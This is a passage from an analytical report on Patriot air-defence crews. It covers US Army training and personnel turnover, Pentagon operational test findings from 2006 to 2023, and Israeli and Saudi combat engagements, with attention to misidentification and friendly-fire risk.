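The twelve tables were still in use when Graves and colleagues did their research. A crew still had to certify on Table VIII before a real mission, although a battery's two main crews were also supposed to pass Table XII. The researchers recorded the following course lengths, which the Army may have changed since.

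| Course | Students | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fire control operator | New enlisted soldiers | 20 weeks |
| Officer basic course | New lieutenants | About 18 weeks, partly on Patriot |
| Warrant officer basic course | Experienced sergeants chosen as technical specialists | 35 weeks |
| Master Gunner | Senior sergeants | 10 weeks |
| Top Gun | Selected officers and warrant officers | 6 weeks |

The enlisted course was only one week longer than in 2006. Officers may have received less Patriot instruction. Their basic course included about four months on Patriot in 2006, but in 2016 the whole technical phase lasted 12 weeks and also covered short-range air defence. The two descriptions may count the material differently, but the figures don't suggest a large increase.

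The Master Gunner course did more to supply the expert coaches that deliberate practice requires. The course, which apparently existed by 2006, teaches sergeants to plan, run and evaluate gunnery training through all twelve tables. About 72 per cent of students graduate. The Top Gun course gives selected officers advanced instruction in the system and in planning missile defences.

Graduates did not always end up training crews. The Army had no official post of battery trainer, so commanders assigned the work as an extra duty. Some of the trainers whom Graves and colleagues met were master gunners, but many had received little or no preparation. One was a specialist, a junior enlisted rank, whose unit chose him because it was short of people and he had a talent for teaching.

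The posts in the van did not go to the people with the most schooling. Every tactical control officer the researchers observed was a lieutenant, although warrant officers could also hold the post, which carried responsibility for deciding whether to fire. Lieutenants had taken the shortest of the three basic courses, only part of which covered Patriot, while warrant officers had taken the longest, usually after years as enlisted Patriot soldiers. In one crew, a private routinely served as the tactical control assistant.

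### Personnel turnover

Even good training is partly wasted if soldiers leave the van soon after they learn the job. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley described Patriot units as very turbulent. He attributed some of the turnover to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and some to ordinary transfers, but a considerable amount to the Army's personnel system, which makes it hard to keep people in one position. Of the 20 soldiers in the 2017 study, 11 had held their current post for six months or less. This fits Hawley's description, though the sample is small and some of the soldiers may have come from other Patriot jobs.

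Turnover also harms crews that are fully certified. The pairs in the 1997 experiment worked better on routine tasks the longer they had been together, and a crew with a new member has to build up that time again. Skills fade quickly without practice, as the battalion warned in its gunnery programme, so a soldier who returns to the van after another assignment has to relearn part of the job.

By 2017 Hawley judged that the training reforms were mostly additions to older courses. He said that training time had not increased substantially and that operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become proficient. Course lengths and soldiers' short time in their posts support both claims. The Pentagon's testers had also concluded that Patriot demanded more expertise than Army training provided. Hawley's description of the content may be a little harsh, because the certification exercises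 before deployment were more varied than an old course with a few incidents added. But a crew spent at most a couple of weeks on them, and they could not replace years of coached practice.

The Army's own account puts more weight on developing leaders. In the Air Defense Artillery Journal (2020), Colonel David Shank, the acting head of the Air Defense School, described a new five-day field exercise that brought together students of all ranks. The school was also about to begin assessing lieutenants on competence in war, fitness, mental toughness and communication, the first in a series of assessments throughout their careers. These measures might help the Army choose better officers for the vans, which the RAND findings on aptitude suggest would be worthwhile, but they did not lengthen a crew's apprenticeship or keep its members together.

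Overseas commitments made that harder. Between May 2019 and February 2020, after a series of confrontations with Iran, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, whose team certified Patriot crews before they deployed, increased its presence in the Middle East by more than 300 per cent. The deployment used more than half of the air and missile defence forces then available from the Army's main command in the United States. The 32nd's commander, Major General Clement Coward, and Major Joshua Urness wrote in the Air Defense Artillery Journal that the headquarters had to accept more risk in overseeing the training and readiness of units at home to support operations abroad.

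## What operational tests from 2006 to 2018 showed

Between 2006 and 2017, the Army ran operational tests of four releases of Patriot software, in which soldiers fought simulated air battles and fired at a few live targets. After each test, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the Army's training had not prepared crews for the hardest parts of the job.

### How the Army tests Patriot

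Contractors, laboratories and military engineers run developmental tests to see how a design is progressing. In an operational test, soldiers like those who will use the system operate it under realistic conditions. *Patriot Modernization* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that an initial operational test must cover every question about effectiveness (how well the system does its job), suitability (matters such as reliability and safety) and survivability (the ability to withstand attack). A Limited User Test covers only some of these questions. PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 had Limited User Tests, while PDB-8 had an initial operational test.

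For most of the air battles, the Army connects a flight simulator to a battery's real equipment, and the crew fights computer-generated targets. Other phases may include continuous operations in the field, data exchanges with other air defence systems, and a few live missile firings. The Army then corrects some faults and repeats part of the test.

The simulated battles are the most useful tests for studying friendly fire because they can include friendly aircraft that a crew might wrongly engage. A live shot mainly shows whether the system can track and hit a target that everyone knows is hostile.

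### PDB-6, 2006 to 2007

According to DOT&E's *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, soldiers tested PDB-6, the Army's software response to the 2003 losses, in simulated battles at Fort Bliss in August and September 2006. They operated the system in the field that November, and the Army repeated some of the simulator runs in early 2007.

The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not recreate the F/A-18 case, in which two batteries and a battalion van all accepted the same false track. DOT&E also asked the Army to upgrade the simulators to model jamming and IFF, which implies that they could not do so properly. That request was still open in fiscal year 2012, so crews in the first three tests may not have faced a realistic simulation of the Tornado's failed transponder.

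DOT&E reported mixed performance against aircraft and cruise missiles. Patriot met its requirements against some ballistic missiles but not others. Data exchange with other air defence systems had improved markedly since 2002, but some problems remained. PDB-6 increased some operators' workload, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

"Mixed performance" against aircraft could mean that crews missed enemy aircraft, shot at friendly ones, or both. Hawley, whose team helped to evaluate the test, reports that fratricides like those of 2003 and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. These conditions included lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly.

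These simulated fratricides are the most direct public evidence that the first round of changes had not solved the problem. But Hawley does not say how many occurred or how many friendly aircraft flew in the scenarios, so nobody can calculate an error rate from his account to compare with the rate in Iraq.

It is also hard to tell how much of the fault lay with the software, because a well-trained crew might have caught some of the errors that this one missed. Hawley's team had watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and become alarmed. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach the required level of performance. The training also gave too little attention to air battles and provided too little useful feedback.

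Hawley calls the result a "hollow test", GAO's term for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but yields little information about the system. He saw planners restrict or script events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Such changes would normally make a test easier, so the simulated fratricides are, if anything, more worrying. Hawley also found that the testers concentrated on hardware and software and expected to learn most of what they needed to know about the soldiers from questionnaires, although he points out that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

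### PDB-6.5, 2008 to 2010

After the PDB-6 test, a Patriot battery tracked a target that imitated an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the system had mistaken the Tornado for, and an operator classified it manually. DOT&E reported that the operators made procedural errors. The Army corrected these errors but could not confirm the corrections because the targets failed in the December 2007 flight test.

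In November and December 2008, the Army ran developmental tests of PDB-6.5. Patriot met most of its objectives, but DOT&E reported that in ground tests the system misclassified targets, engaged some it should have left alone, failed to engage others it should have engaged, and fired too many interceptors at some. The Army could not test Mode 5. Developmental tests are meant to find such faults before soldiers receive the software, so these incidents do not show how the fielded version behaved. However, misclassification and wrongful engagements were still occurring in testing more than five years after the shootdowns.

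The Army held a trial of its operating procedures at Fort Bliss in May 2009 but cut it short for lack of money and time. It could test only 84 of the 102 critical tasks. It confirmed 19 of these, made minor changes to 19 and rewrote the other 46. DOT&E later concluded that the lack of a thorough trial had harmed the operational test, because crews used engagement procedures that reduced Patriot's performance against some threats.

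The Limited User Test ran from November 2009 to July 2010 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. For the first time, the Army had two synchronized simulators, and a battalion could see the combined air picture from two batteries. Testers could therefore study how batteries and their headquarters share a mistake, but it is not publicly known whether they did. The Army left out the phases for continuous operations and for work with other air defence systems.

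DOT&E found better performance against some threats and worse against others. It could not determine overall performance against aircraft, cruise missiles or drones because the Army's project office had not done the simulations needed to estimate whether an interceptor would destroy its target. The lack of simulations would not have prevented testers from counting shots at friendly aircraft, since the simulations concern what happens after launch, but DOT&E published no such count.

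DOT&E concluded that "Patriot system complexity has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training", and told the Army to train soldiers to the level that PDB-6.5 required. This judgment on the crews was harsher than the one in 2007, which had limited the criticism to some operations.

### PDB-7, 2012 to 2013

The PDB-7 test began at White Sands on 31 May 2012 and ended in January 2013. The Army had planned equal numbers of simulator runs with and without a new interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE. It completed all the runs without the MSE, but Patriot was out of service so often that the soldiers had finished only a fifth of the runs with it when DOT&E first reported. GAO later reported that Patriot averaged about 11 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 20. The radar caused more than 70 per cent of these failures.

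Before the test, the Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. This left the unit with many inexperienced users and large differences in skill. DOT&E found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in the two earlier tests. It said the transfers had made the problem worse.

In the live firing, the crews were not supposed to know when the targets took off, but a mistake by the testers let them hear the launches over the range's communications network. DOT&E could not tell what effect this had. It asked the Army to launch future targets without warning and at less predictable times, and was still asking in fiscal year 2017.

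PDB-7 again improved performance against some threats and worsened it against others. The details are in a classified April 2013 report. GAO, whose staff read the operational test reports and questioned testing officials, published more about friendly fire. It found that the Army had made significant improvements since 2003, but that Patriot still had limited ability to "accurately classify, identify, and discriminate" between aircraft, missiles and other objects. GAO wrote that if the Army did not address Patriot's shortfalls, the risks ranged from wasted missiles and wrongful engagements to mission failure or fratricide.

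### PDB-8, 2015 to 2018

The developmental test of PDB-8, from July 2015 to July 2016, showed that Patriot still had problems with classification and identification. In the ground phase, it did not always detect, classify or discriminate between targets properly. It also queried aircraft by IFF too often, and its IFF seemed to work less well than in PDB-7. According to DOT&E, the Army changed the software and planned to check the corrections in the operational test. DOT&E has not published the result.

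The operational test ran from September 2016 to November 2017. Patriot intercepted all five live targets (four ballistic missiles and a cruise missile). The Army had also planned to shoot at an aircraft that used countermeasures, but postponed that to the next release. In July 2016, a Patriot had destroyed a full-size manoeuvring aircraft in a developmental flight test, although without the jamming the test plan required.

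DOT&E repeated its finding that training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements. It has never publicly defined "complex". The term probably covers mixed attacks by missiles and aircraft, but may not refer specifically to ambiguous tracks like those of 2003.

DOT&E's next annual report was somewhat more favourable. It found PDB-8 comparable to or better than PDB-7 in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. It also reported that the "long-standing shortfalls" in reliability and training continued, and found new problems in human-systems integration, meaning how well the equipment suits the people who use it. The new consoles that PDB-8 brought American crews may have contributed to these new problems, but the details are in a classified report of April 2018.

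### After 2018

The Army's next test, in April 2019, covered only cybersecurity, according to DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*. The next chance to reassess the crews was the user test of PDB-8.1. The U.S. Army's *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades* (2022) reported that this test began in June 2022 with 65 soldiers and 135 civilian employees. It continued until October 2023.

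DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 chapter, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, states that Patriot "continues to address shortfalls in reliability, training, and survivability". DOT&E wrote the chapter before it published its assessment of the PDB-8.1 test in December 2023, so the statement may rest on older evidence. Because that assessment is classified, DOT&E's public findings on training have not changed since 2018, and outsiders cannot tell whether crews did better in the latest test.

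The Army filled one gap in August 2023, when a PDB-8.1 battery intercepted an aircraft target that was jamming it. The target was smaller than a real aircraft, and the shot was part of a developmental test.

### How much the tests can show

The flight tests associated with the four operational tests used very few targets. The table leaves out purely developmental shots. For PDB-6.5, the Army combined developmental and operational flight tests.

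| Release | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2 intercepted | 1 intercepted | None |
| PDB-6.5 | 3 intercepted | 1 intercepted, 1 deliberately spared | 1 small-scale target intercepted |
| PDB-7 | 1 intercepted, 1 broke up before the interceptors arrived | 1 intercepted | None |
| PDB-8 | 4 intercepted | 1 intercepted | None |

The PDB-8 test's five hits out of five were a good result but weak statistical evidence of a high hit rate. A system that hit only 55 per cent of such targets would still hit five in a row about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The test record provides even less evidence about the risk of friendly fire, because every target was meant to be engaged.

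Starting in fiscal year 2005, DOT&E asked the Army to test Patriot during joint and allied exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. Such exercises would resemble the crowded airspace over Iraq much more closely than a simulator or firing range does. In fiscal year 2017, DOT&E still listed the request as open and still wanted the long-postponed live-fire test against an anti-radiation missile target.

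The test results could understate or overstate how well deployed crews would perform. The Army took experienced soldiers from the PDB-7 test unit to strengthen units that were about to deploy, so deployed crews were probably better than the ones DOT&E observed. But a crew in a test knows that something is about to happen, while a deployed crew may have to recognize a false track after many uneventful hours. Short tests with scheduled targets provide little evidence of how well crews can do that.

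The Army later created a dedicated test detachment to relieve operational units of testing, and its soldiers took part in the PDB-8.1 test. This should reduce the disruption caused by transfers. But the detachment's members may become more practised at tests than ordinary crews, and so less representative of them.

DOT&E's finding on training is more persuasive than any single result because it recurred with four software releases over 11 years. Hawley's account is not fully independent of the PDB-6 verdict, since his team took part in that test. The three later verdicts came from separate tests, and DOT&E attributed part of the problem to the loss of experienced operators only in the PDB-7 test. The evidence that the software still caused wrongful engagements is thinner, consisting of Hawley's report of an unspecified number of fratricides, the 2008 ground tests and GAO's unclassified summary.

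### Why the Army fielded each release

The Army fielded all four releases despite these findings. For PDB-6, it sought a conditional release, which lets units receive a system while work on its faults continues. Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support this and was promised that the Army would fix the problems later. In its request, the Army mostly ignored the human performance and training problems found in the test.

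The Army repaired equipment more readily than training, partly because of its rules. When a test revealed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan, which the Army's independent evaluator monitored. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands that trained soldiers. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to reply. Hawley found that officials had often dismissed weak performance in earlier tests as a training matter to be fixed later, and that hardly anyone then did so.

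Less is public about the decision to field PDB-6.5, which was in use by the end of 2011. DOT&E then rated Patriot effective against some threats and only "partially suitable", mainly because its radar was unreliable. It also noted that the Army had run the final check of the fielded software without representative soldiers at the controls.

According to GAO, the Army released PDB-7 in 2013 because it tracked threats better, could follow targets through debris, and had an improved user interface. The Army sought an urgent release of PDB-8 so that fielding could begin in fiscal year 2017, before the operational test finished. It told GAO that this would "relieve stress on the force". DOT&E later wrote that the test data supported the decision to field PDB-8.

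Congress cut the funds requested for Patriot software by at least half in each year from fiscal 2013 to 2015, almost $200 million in total. Programme officials told GAO that the cuts had led them to move some planned capabilities from PDB-8 to PDB-8.1.

Fielding the releases is easier to defend than failing to change the training. Keeping PDB-7 would have left crews with more false tracks and weaker identification, without making them more expert. But each release gave crews more to learn, and by 2010 DOT&E had told the Army that the system was too complex for the training they received. Seven years later, DOT&E still listed "Improve Patriot training" among its recommendations to the Army.

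## Patriot in Israel and Saudi Arabia, 2014 to 2024

Foreign crews were firing Patriot in combat while DOT&E kept finding American crews underprepared in tests. Israel used it against aircraft and drones, mostly near its border with Syria. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used it against missiles and drones from Yemen. These crews followed national rules and trained in national programmes, so their record is evidence about Patriot's equipment and the general principle of human control over firing, but not about US Army procedure. It is also unclear which software release each battery was running when it fired.

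### Who orders a shot in Israel

The Israeli Air Force runs the country's fighters and its Patriot batteries. When an enemy aircraft approaches, the air force takes a few minutes to decide how to respond and which weapon to use, according to the Israel Defense Forces article *Aerial Defense Against Enemy Infiltrations* (2014). If it chooses Patriot, a control group called "Sheinav" takes over and picks the battery. Everyone in that group has operated a Patriot battery.

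This resembles the centralized control that American doctrine prefers against aircraft. The main difference is that Israel's Patriot batteries and fighters belong to one service, under the same headquarters, whereas the US Army needs a fire control officer to link two services. Israel's arrangement should make it easier to recognize a friendly jet, although the IDF does not describe how the check works or name the officer who approved any particular shot.

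Israeli crews also practised a great deal. According to the IDF article, they spent 20 to 30 hours a week in simulation, and an officer took at least 31 months to reach the van. At that weekly rate, a soldier would need three to five years to reach the 5,000 hours that Hawley's team used as a rule of thumb. However, the article was written to show the force at its best, and the weekly figure may describe a tense summer more than an ordinary year.

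### Israel's engagements, 2014 to 2018

Public accounts describe at least 12 occasions in these years when Israel fired Patriots at aircraft or drones. Ten ended in a hit.

| Date | Target | Identification and timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 17 July 2014 | Two Hamas drones | Both came from Gaza; Israel detected the first one late | Hit both |
| 31 August 2014 | Drone from Syria | No details | Hit |
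| 23 September 2014 | Syrian Su-24 jet | About 80 seconds, but accounts differ on what the figure measures | Hit |
| 17 July 2016 | Russian drone | At least seven calls to Russian forces in about 20 minutes | Missed |
| April, September and November 2017 | Two Syrian drones and one Hezbollah drone | No details on timing | Hit all three |
| 24 June 2018 | Drone in Syrian airspace | Israel said it knew at once that Russia was not flying it | Missed |
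| 11 July 2018 | Drone that Israel called Syrian | About 16 minutes, including a check with Russian forces | Hit |
| 13 July 2018 | Syrian drone | It was inside the demilitarized zone | Hit |
| 24 July 2018 | Syrian Sukhoi jet | Israel tracked it from its base | Hit |

The exact count is uncertain. *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists two Syrian drones in 2014, while the IDF mentions one.

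According to Wikipedia, the Hamas drones were Patriot's first undisputed kills of enemy aircraft, and the Su-24 was the first crewed enemy aircraft it is known to have shot down. Patriot had shot down two friendly crewed aircraft 11 years earlier.

Detecting the drones from Gaza was a problem. Globes' *IAF downs drone over Ashdod* reported that residents of Ashdod heard the first drone for some time without realizing what it was, and that the military began investigating why it had taken so long to notice. Late detection can cause a crew to fire at the wrong target if it leaves them too little time to check, but there is no sign that it did so here.

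### The two Syrian jets

On the morning of 23 September 2014, a Syrian Su-24 attack jet entered the airspace over the Israeli-occupied Golan Heights. It flew only 800 metres in, at 10,000 to 14,000 feet, according to The Aviationist's *Video shows Syrian Su-24 Fencer shot down by Israeli Patriot* (2014). Both crew members ejected after an Israeli Patriot missile hit the jet.

Three accounts of the shootdown give a time of one minute and 20 seconds, but for different intervals. The Aviationist gives it as the time from the final decision to the hit. Israel Radio, quoted in Bender's *Israel Downs Syrian Jet in Golan Heights*, counted from when Israel identified the jet. *Israel shoots down Syrian fighter jet* reports that the decision came after the jet had spent that long in Israeli airspace.

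The third version is the hardest to reconcile with the distance. At 200 metres per second, a moderate speed for its type, the jet would have covered 16 kilometres in 80 seconds, so it could have stayed within 800 metres of the line only by flying along it or turning. If Israel Radio was right, the air force identified the jet, decided to fire, fired and hit it in little more than the one minute that the British board thought the crew that shot down the Tornado had. If The Aviationist was right, the air force deliberated before the 80 seconds began, and how long that took is not publicly known.

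An Israeli official later corrected early reports that the jet was a MiG, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel: Syrian jet shot down after violating airspace*. It is unclear whether the air force itself ever misidentified the jet. Military sources believed the crew had strayed over the line while on a mission to bomb Syrian rebels.

The second jet, on 24 July 2018, flew about two kilometres into Israeli airspace before two Patriots from Safed hit it. Captain Or Na'aman commanded the battery, as she had during the drone interception on 11 July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Double whammy* (2018). The pilot died, and Israelis later concluded that he had probably made a navigation error.

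Israel at first identified the aircraft only as a Russian-made Sukhoi, according to The War Zone's *Israel Shoots Down Syrian Jet As Tensions Along The Two Countries' Border* (2018). The type alone could not show whose it was, because Russia was also flying Sukhois over Syria. DW's *Israel shoots down Syrian fighter jet 'in Israeli airspace'* (2018) reported that an Israeli spokesman said the plane was Syrian, because the military had followed it from the T4 air base in central Syria.

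That long track also gave Israel time to decide whether to fire. A jet flying at 250 metres per second crosses two kilometres in eight seconds, less than even Hawley's short estimate for the Tornado crew, so the air force must have made most of its decision before the jet reached the line. According to the IDF (2018), it had also sent warnings that day through several channels, including the United Nations, while the crew that fired on the Tornado had nothing comparable.

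Syria said that Israel had hit the jet in Syrian airspace, and Russia protested. According to an Israeli news site quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Israel responded by showing the Russians radar images. Everyone agreed on whose aircraft it was but disagreed about which side of the border it had been on.

In both cases Israel apparently identified the aircraft correctly and shot it down even though its crew was not attacking Israel. Israel's rule seems to depend on location, so an enemy warplane that crosses the line is a target even if its pilot is lost. A battery can apply such a rule easily and quickly. The rule also makes good identification more important, because a lost or damaged friendly jet can cross the same line.

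### Drones and the Russian hotline

After Russian forces arrived in Syria in September 2015, Israeli crews had to distinguish Russian aircraft from both Israeli and enemy aircraft, because Israel did not want to fight Russia. A Russian aircraft would presumably not answer an Israeli IFF query, so Israel used a telephone hotline to the Russian command.

The hotline failed to identify a Russian drone that crossed into northern Israel on 17 July 2016. The drone came from a Russian-controlled base near Damascus and circled above a kibbutz. Defense News' *Israeli Probe Backs Russian Claims of Accidental Drone Border Breach*, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reports that Israeli officers called the Russians at least seven times in about 20 minutes, and that the Russians denied each time that the drone was theirs. The Israeli air force confirmed that none of its own drones was missing and then ordered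 the drone shot down. Two Patriots and an air-to-air missile from an F-16 all missed. Russia later admitted that the drone was its own and blamed human error.

On the day of the incursion, a spokesman said the military had "fully tracked" the UAV and tried three times to intercept it, according to Defense News' *Syrian launched UAV evades Israeli air defenses* (2016). Shrapnel from the missiles lightly wounded a 14-year-old girl at another kibbutz, TPS-IL's *IDF: Two Patriot Missiles Fired at UAV That Crossed into Israel* (2016) reported.

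This is the clearest mistaken engagement in the Israeli record. According to JTA, Israel initially suspected Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and had never before fired on a Russian aircraft operating from Syria. Israel avoided a worse quarrel with Moscow only because the missiles missed. Russia was not an ally, so the engagement was not fratricide, and the drone had violated Israeli airspace.

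The episode shows that more time and a second source do not always prevent such errors. The Israelis had 20 minutes, had accounted for their own aircraft and had asked the one party that should have known, which gave them a wrong answer seven times. A similar mistake by an air controller in 2003 could have defeated the Air Force's rule that it must approve every Patriot shot.

Two years later, on 11 July 2018, a drone entered Israel from Syria after passing over Jordan. The Israeli military waited about 16 minutes before shooting it down with a single Patriot, 10 kilometres inside the country. When critics asked why it had taken so long, the spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Conricus, replied, "It is a dense airspace. Additional caution was needed", according to The Times of Israel's *To rule out a Russian link, IDF waited 16 minutes before downing* (2018). Russia was flying many missions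 over southern Syria that week to support a Syrian offensive. Conricus said that Israel had checked with the Russians in real time.

Israel had also sent up four fighters and two attack helicopters, which could have shot the drone down if it had proved dangerous. This made the delay safer for people on the ground, but it also put crewed aircraft in the air during a Patriot engagement, which increased the harm a mistake could do.

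The IDF's *Syrian UAV intercepted in northern Israel* (2018) states that the drone belonged to the Syrian armed forces. *#BreakingSyria* (2018), by DFRLab, a research group that works from public images, found otherwise. DFRLab's analysts compared photographs of the wreckage with a Russian Forpost and saw a strong resemblance in the antenna and rudders. Russia's air force had dozens of Forposts, which are licensed copies of the Israeli Searcher drone.

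If DFRLab was right that Russia was flying the drone, Israel repeated its mistake of 2016, but this time hit the aircraft. The public evidence is suggestive but too thin to settle the question. The analysts could not determine where the photographs were taken, and a drone's model does not prove who was operating it. However, Israel had good reason not to announce that it had shot down a Russian aircraft on a day when its prime minister was visiting Moscow.

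Israel did not always wait for a drone to cross the border. On 24 June 2018, it fired at one that was still in Syrian airspace. The missile missed and the drone left the area, according to CSIS's *Israel Launches Patriot at UAV* (2018). A Syrian commander said the drone was taking part in local operations in southern Syria. Conricus later explained that it had been clear immediately that Russia was not involved. Israel apparently checked more when it was less sure who owned a drone, and accepted that it might sometimes shoot at one that was never going to cross the border.

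None of these accounts describes an Israeli Patriot hitting an Israeli or allied aircraft. That is a good result, but 12 engagements are few, and the circumstances differed from those of the 2003 losses. Israel correctly treated the targets as aircraft or drones, so decisions went up to the air force. A drone that circles for 20 minutes leaves time for telephone calls, whereas the crews in 2003 mistook aircraft for missiles and had no time for such calls.

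### The end of Israeli Patriot service

Israel's last Patriot unit, Battalion 138, has switched to Iron Dome. Lappin and Binnie report in *Israel retires last Patriots* that Israel made the final decision to switch during the fighting that began in 2023. It wanted to replace its last foreign air defence system with a domestic one that it could upgrade quickly as its enemies adapted. The battalion had kept its Patriots at constant readiness before the war but rarely intercepted anything. By 26 September 2025, it was operating an Iron Dome battery near the southern port of Eilat, according to the IDF's *Commander of the Israeli Air Force at an Iron Dome Battery* (2025).

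Mistaken engagements do not appear among the reported reasons. The retirement therefore provides no evidence about Patriot's safety in either direction.

### Saudi Arabia and missiles from Yemen

A Saudi-led coalition began air strikes in Yemen in March 2015 against the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement. The Houthis fired back at Saudi cities, air bases and oil facilities. The coalition's first reported Patriot interceptions came that June, and by CSIS's count it has engaged Houthi missiles up to 177 times. Raytheon said Arab operators shot down more than 100 tactical ballistic missiles between 2015 and 2017, according to The War Zone's *Saudi's 'Mad Minute' Of Patriot Intercepts Shines Light On Growing Challenges*.

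A crew may have very little time to respond. In 2019, a single Saudi battery intercepted six missiles aimed at the city of Jazan in just under 50 seconds. Saudi officers said the battery fired one interceptor every six seconds, a pace that would have allowed about nine launches in that time. Saudi batteries reportedly fire at least two interceptors at each missile, which would have required at least 12. Either the crew did not follow that practice or one of the figures is imprecise.

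Six missiles in 50 seconds leaves about eight seconds for each, less than the ten-second minimum that Bertuccelli allowed for verifying and identifying a single track. The Saudi account does not give the operating mode, but the crew probably let the system fire automatically or approved the shots as a group. The risk was low because several objects falling on ballistic arcs from the direction of Yemen were very unlikely to be friendly. It would have been much higher if coalition jets had been returning through the same airspace.

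Saudi claims of success are often disputed. According to CSIS's *Saudi Arabia Intercepts 4 Ballistic Missiles* (2017), the Saudis reported in March 2017 that they had intercepted four missiles aimed at Khamis Mushayt, the site of a major air base, and the nearby city of Abha, but pro-Houthi media claimed three hits on the base. That November, Saudi Arabia said it had stopped a missile aimed at Riyadh's airport. A team led by missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis studied the debris for The New York Times and concluded that the warhead had probably flown on and exploded near a terminal.

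On 25 March 2018, the Saudis said they had intercepted all seven missiles fired at the country. Videos from Riyadh appeared to show one interceptor turning around in flight and exploding on the ground, and another blowing up soon after launch. CSIS reported that after another attack on Riyadh on 11 April, a social media post appeared to show debris in the city, although the body of the Houthi missile came down in the desert. Binnie (2021) reports that another Saudi interceptor seems to have malfunctioned during an attack on 4 September 2021, but does not clearly identify it as a Patriot.

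A stray interceptor can kill the people a Patriot battery is meant to protect. But in these incidents the crews had chosen real, hostile targets, so the failures provide little evidence about how Patriot classifies and identifies aircraft.

Saudi air defences failed in a different way on 14 September 2019, when drones and cruise missiles struck the Abqaiq oil plant and the Khurais oil field. The defences neither gave useful warning nor stopped the attack. The Houthis claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. Such an attack was hard for Patriot to detect because its radar covers only part of the sky at a time, as CSIS notes, and the curve of the earth hides low targets. Even over flat ground, a radar antenna four metres high cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres until it comes within about 37 kilometres.

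Such failures can still make friendly fire more likely later, because they give commanders a reason to let crews shoot sooner at small, slow tracks. Coalition crews in Yemen already had such a reason, since the Houthis were using drones to disable Patriot batteries there, according to Conflict Armament Research's *'Kamikaze' drones used by Houthi forces to attack Coalition missile defence systems*. The coalition also flew its own drones.

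### Possible friendly fire in the coalition

In the deadliest case, a Saudi Black Hawk helicopter crashed in Yemen's Marib province on 18 April 2017, killing 12 Saudi soldiers. Naharnet's *'Friendly Fire' Downed Saudi Helicopter in Yemen* (2017) quoted a senior Yemeni officer as saying that the ground operations centre had not identified the helicopter and "the air defense system was triggered automatically". The Yemeni defence ministry's news site blamed an incorrect reading caused by a technical error. It placed the crash five kilometres from the landing site and beyond the range of rebel weapons. The coalition's spokesman neither confirmed nor denied this.

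The weapon was probably not Patriot, although the description resembles the losses of 2003. The Polish aviation magazine Altair, in *Zestrzelenie Black Hawka w Jemenie* (2017), cited reports that the weapon was a Pantsir-S1, a Russian-made short-range system, and other reports that rebels had shot the helicopter down. A user-written Aviation Safety Network entry, *Accident Sikorsky UH-60L Black Hawk, Tuesday 18 April 2017* (2017), also names the Pantsir. Neither is strong evidence, but no comparable report names Patriot. According to TRT World, the Yemeni ministry did not say on its site who had fired.

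A Patriot is more likely to have shot down a Saudi drone lost in April 2019. The coalition announced it had shot down a Houthi drone, but the first pictures from the crash site at Seiyun, in eastern Yemen, showed a Chinese-made CH-4B, a type the Saudi air force flies, according to Defence Blog (2019). Unnamed sources attributed the shot to a Patriot. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 223898*, a user-written entry, adds that the crew mistook the aircraft for an Iranian-designed drone, but it relies on a partisan website.

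The report may also have merged two events. The coalition's statement was about a drone heading on a Sunday night for Asir, a Saudi region several hundred kilometres from Seiyun. The Aviation Safety Network entry dates the loss of the CH-4B to the following Wednesday. The wreckage is good evidence that Saudi Arabia lost a drone, but it does not show that a coalition battery shot it down or that the battery was a Patriot.

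So the only report of a Patriot fratricide in the coalition is poorly supported, and it involved no deaths. Saudi secrecy makes this record weaker evidence. Coalition statements often leave the cause of a loss in doubt. For example, Wikipedia's *List of aviation shootdowns and accidents during the Saudi Arabian-led intervention* reports that the coalition blamed a technical fault for the crash of an Emirati Mirage near Aden, while other sources said militants had shot it down. A government could similarly describe a Patriot fratricide as an accident, though this would be harder over a Saudi city, where residents film interceptions, than over the Yemeni desert.

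### Friendly and hostile traffic compared with 2003

In Iraq, Patriot made nine engagements against real missiles and two wrongful ones. At the same ratio, the 177 engagements in the Yemen war would have been accompanied by about 39 wrongful ones. Even a secretive government would have struggled to hide that many.

That comparison makes the coalition look better than it should, though, because the danger depends mainly on how many friendly aircraft fly past the batteries. The number of coalition flights within range of Patriot radars is not public, but matching the 2003 ratio of about 4,000 flights per engagement would have taken roughly 700,000 flights for the coalition's 177 engagements. Saudi crews therefore probably saw fewer friendly aircraft for each missile than the Americans did.

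The loss rate per flight is a fairer test. If coalition aircraft made 60,000 flights past Patriot batteries, the expected number of losses at the 2003 rate of about one per 20,000 sorties would be three, and the chance of none would be about 5 per cent (e^−3). If they made only 10,000, the chance of none would be about 61 per cent, so having no losses would be very little evidence that the rate had fallen.

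Because the Houthis lacked aircraft, almost any crewed aircraft on a Saudi screen was friendly, as in Iraq. A crew could avoid many errors by never firing at one, but that rule does not protect an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile. Saudi batteries faced this danger at Khamis Mushayt, where Patriots defended an air base under missile attack and returning jets had to fly past them.

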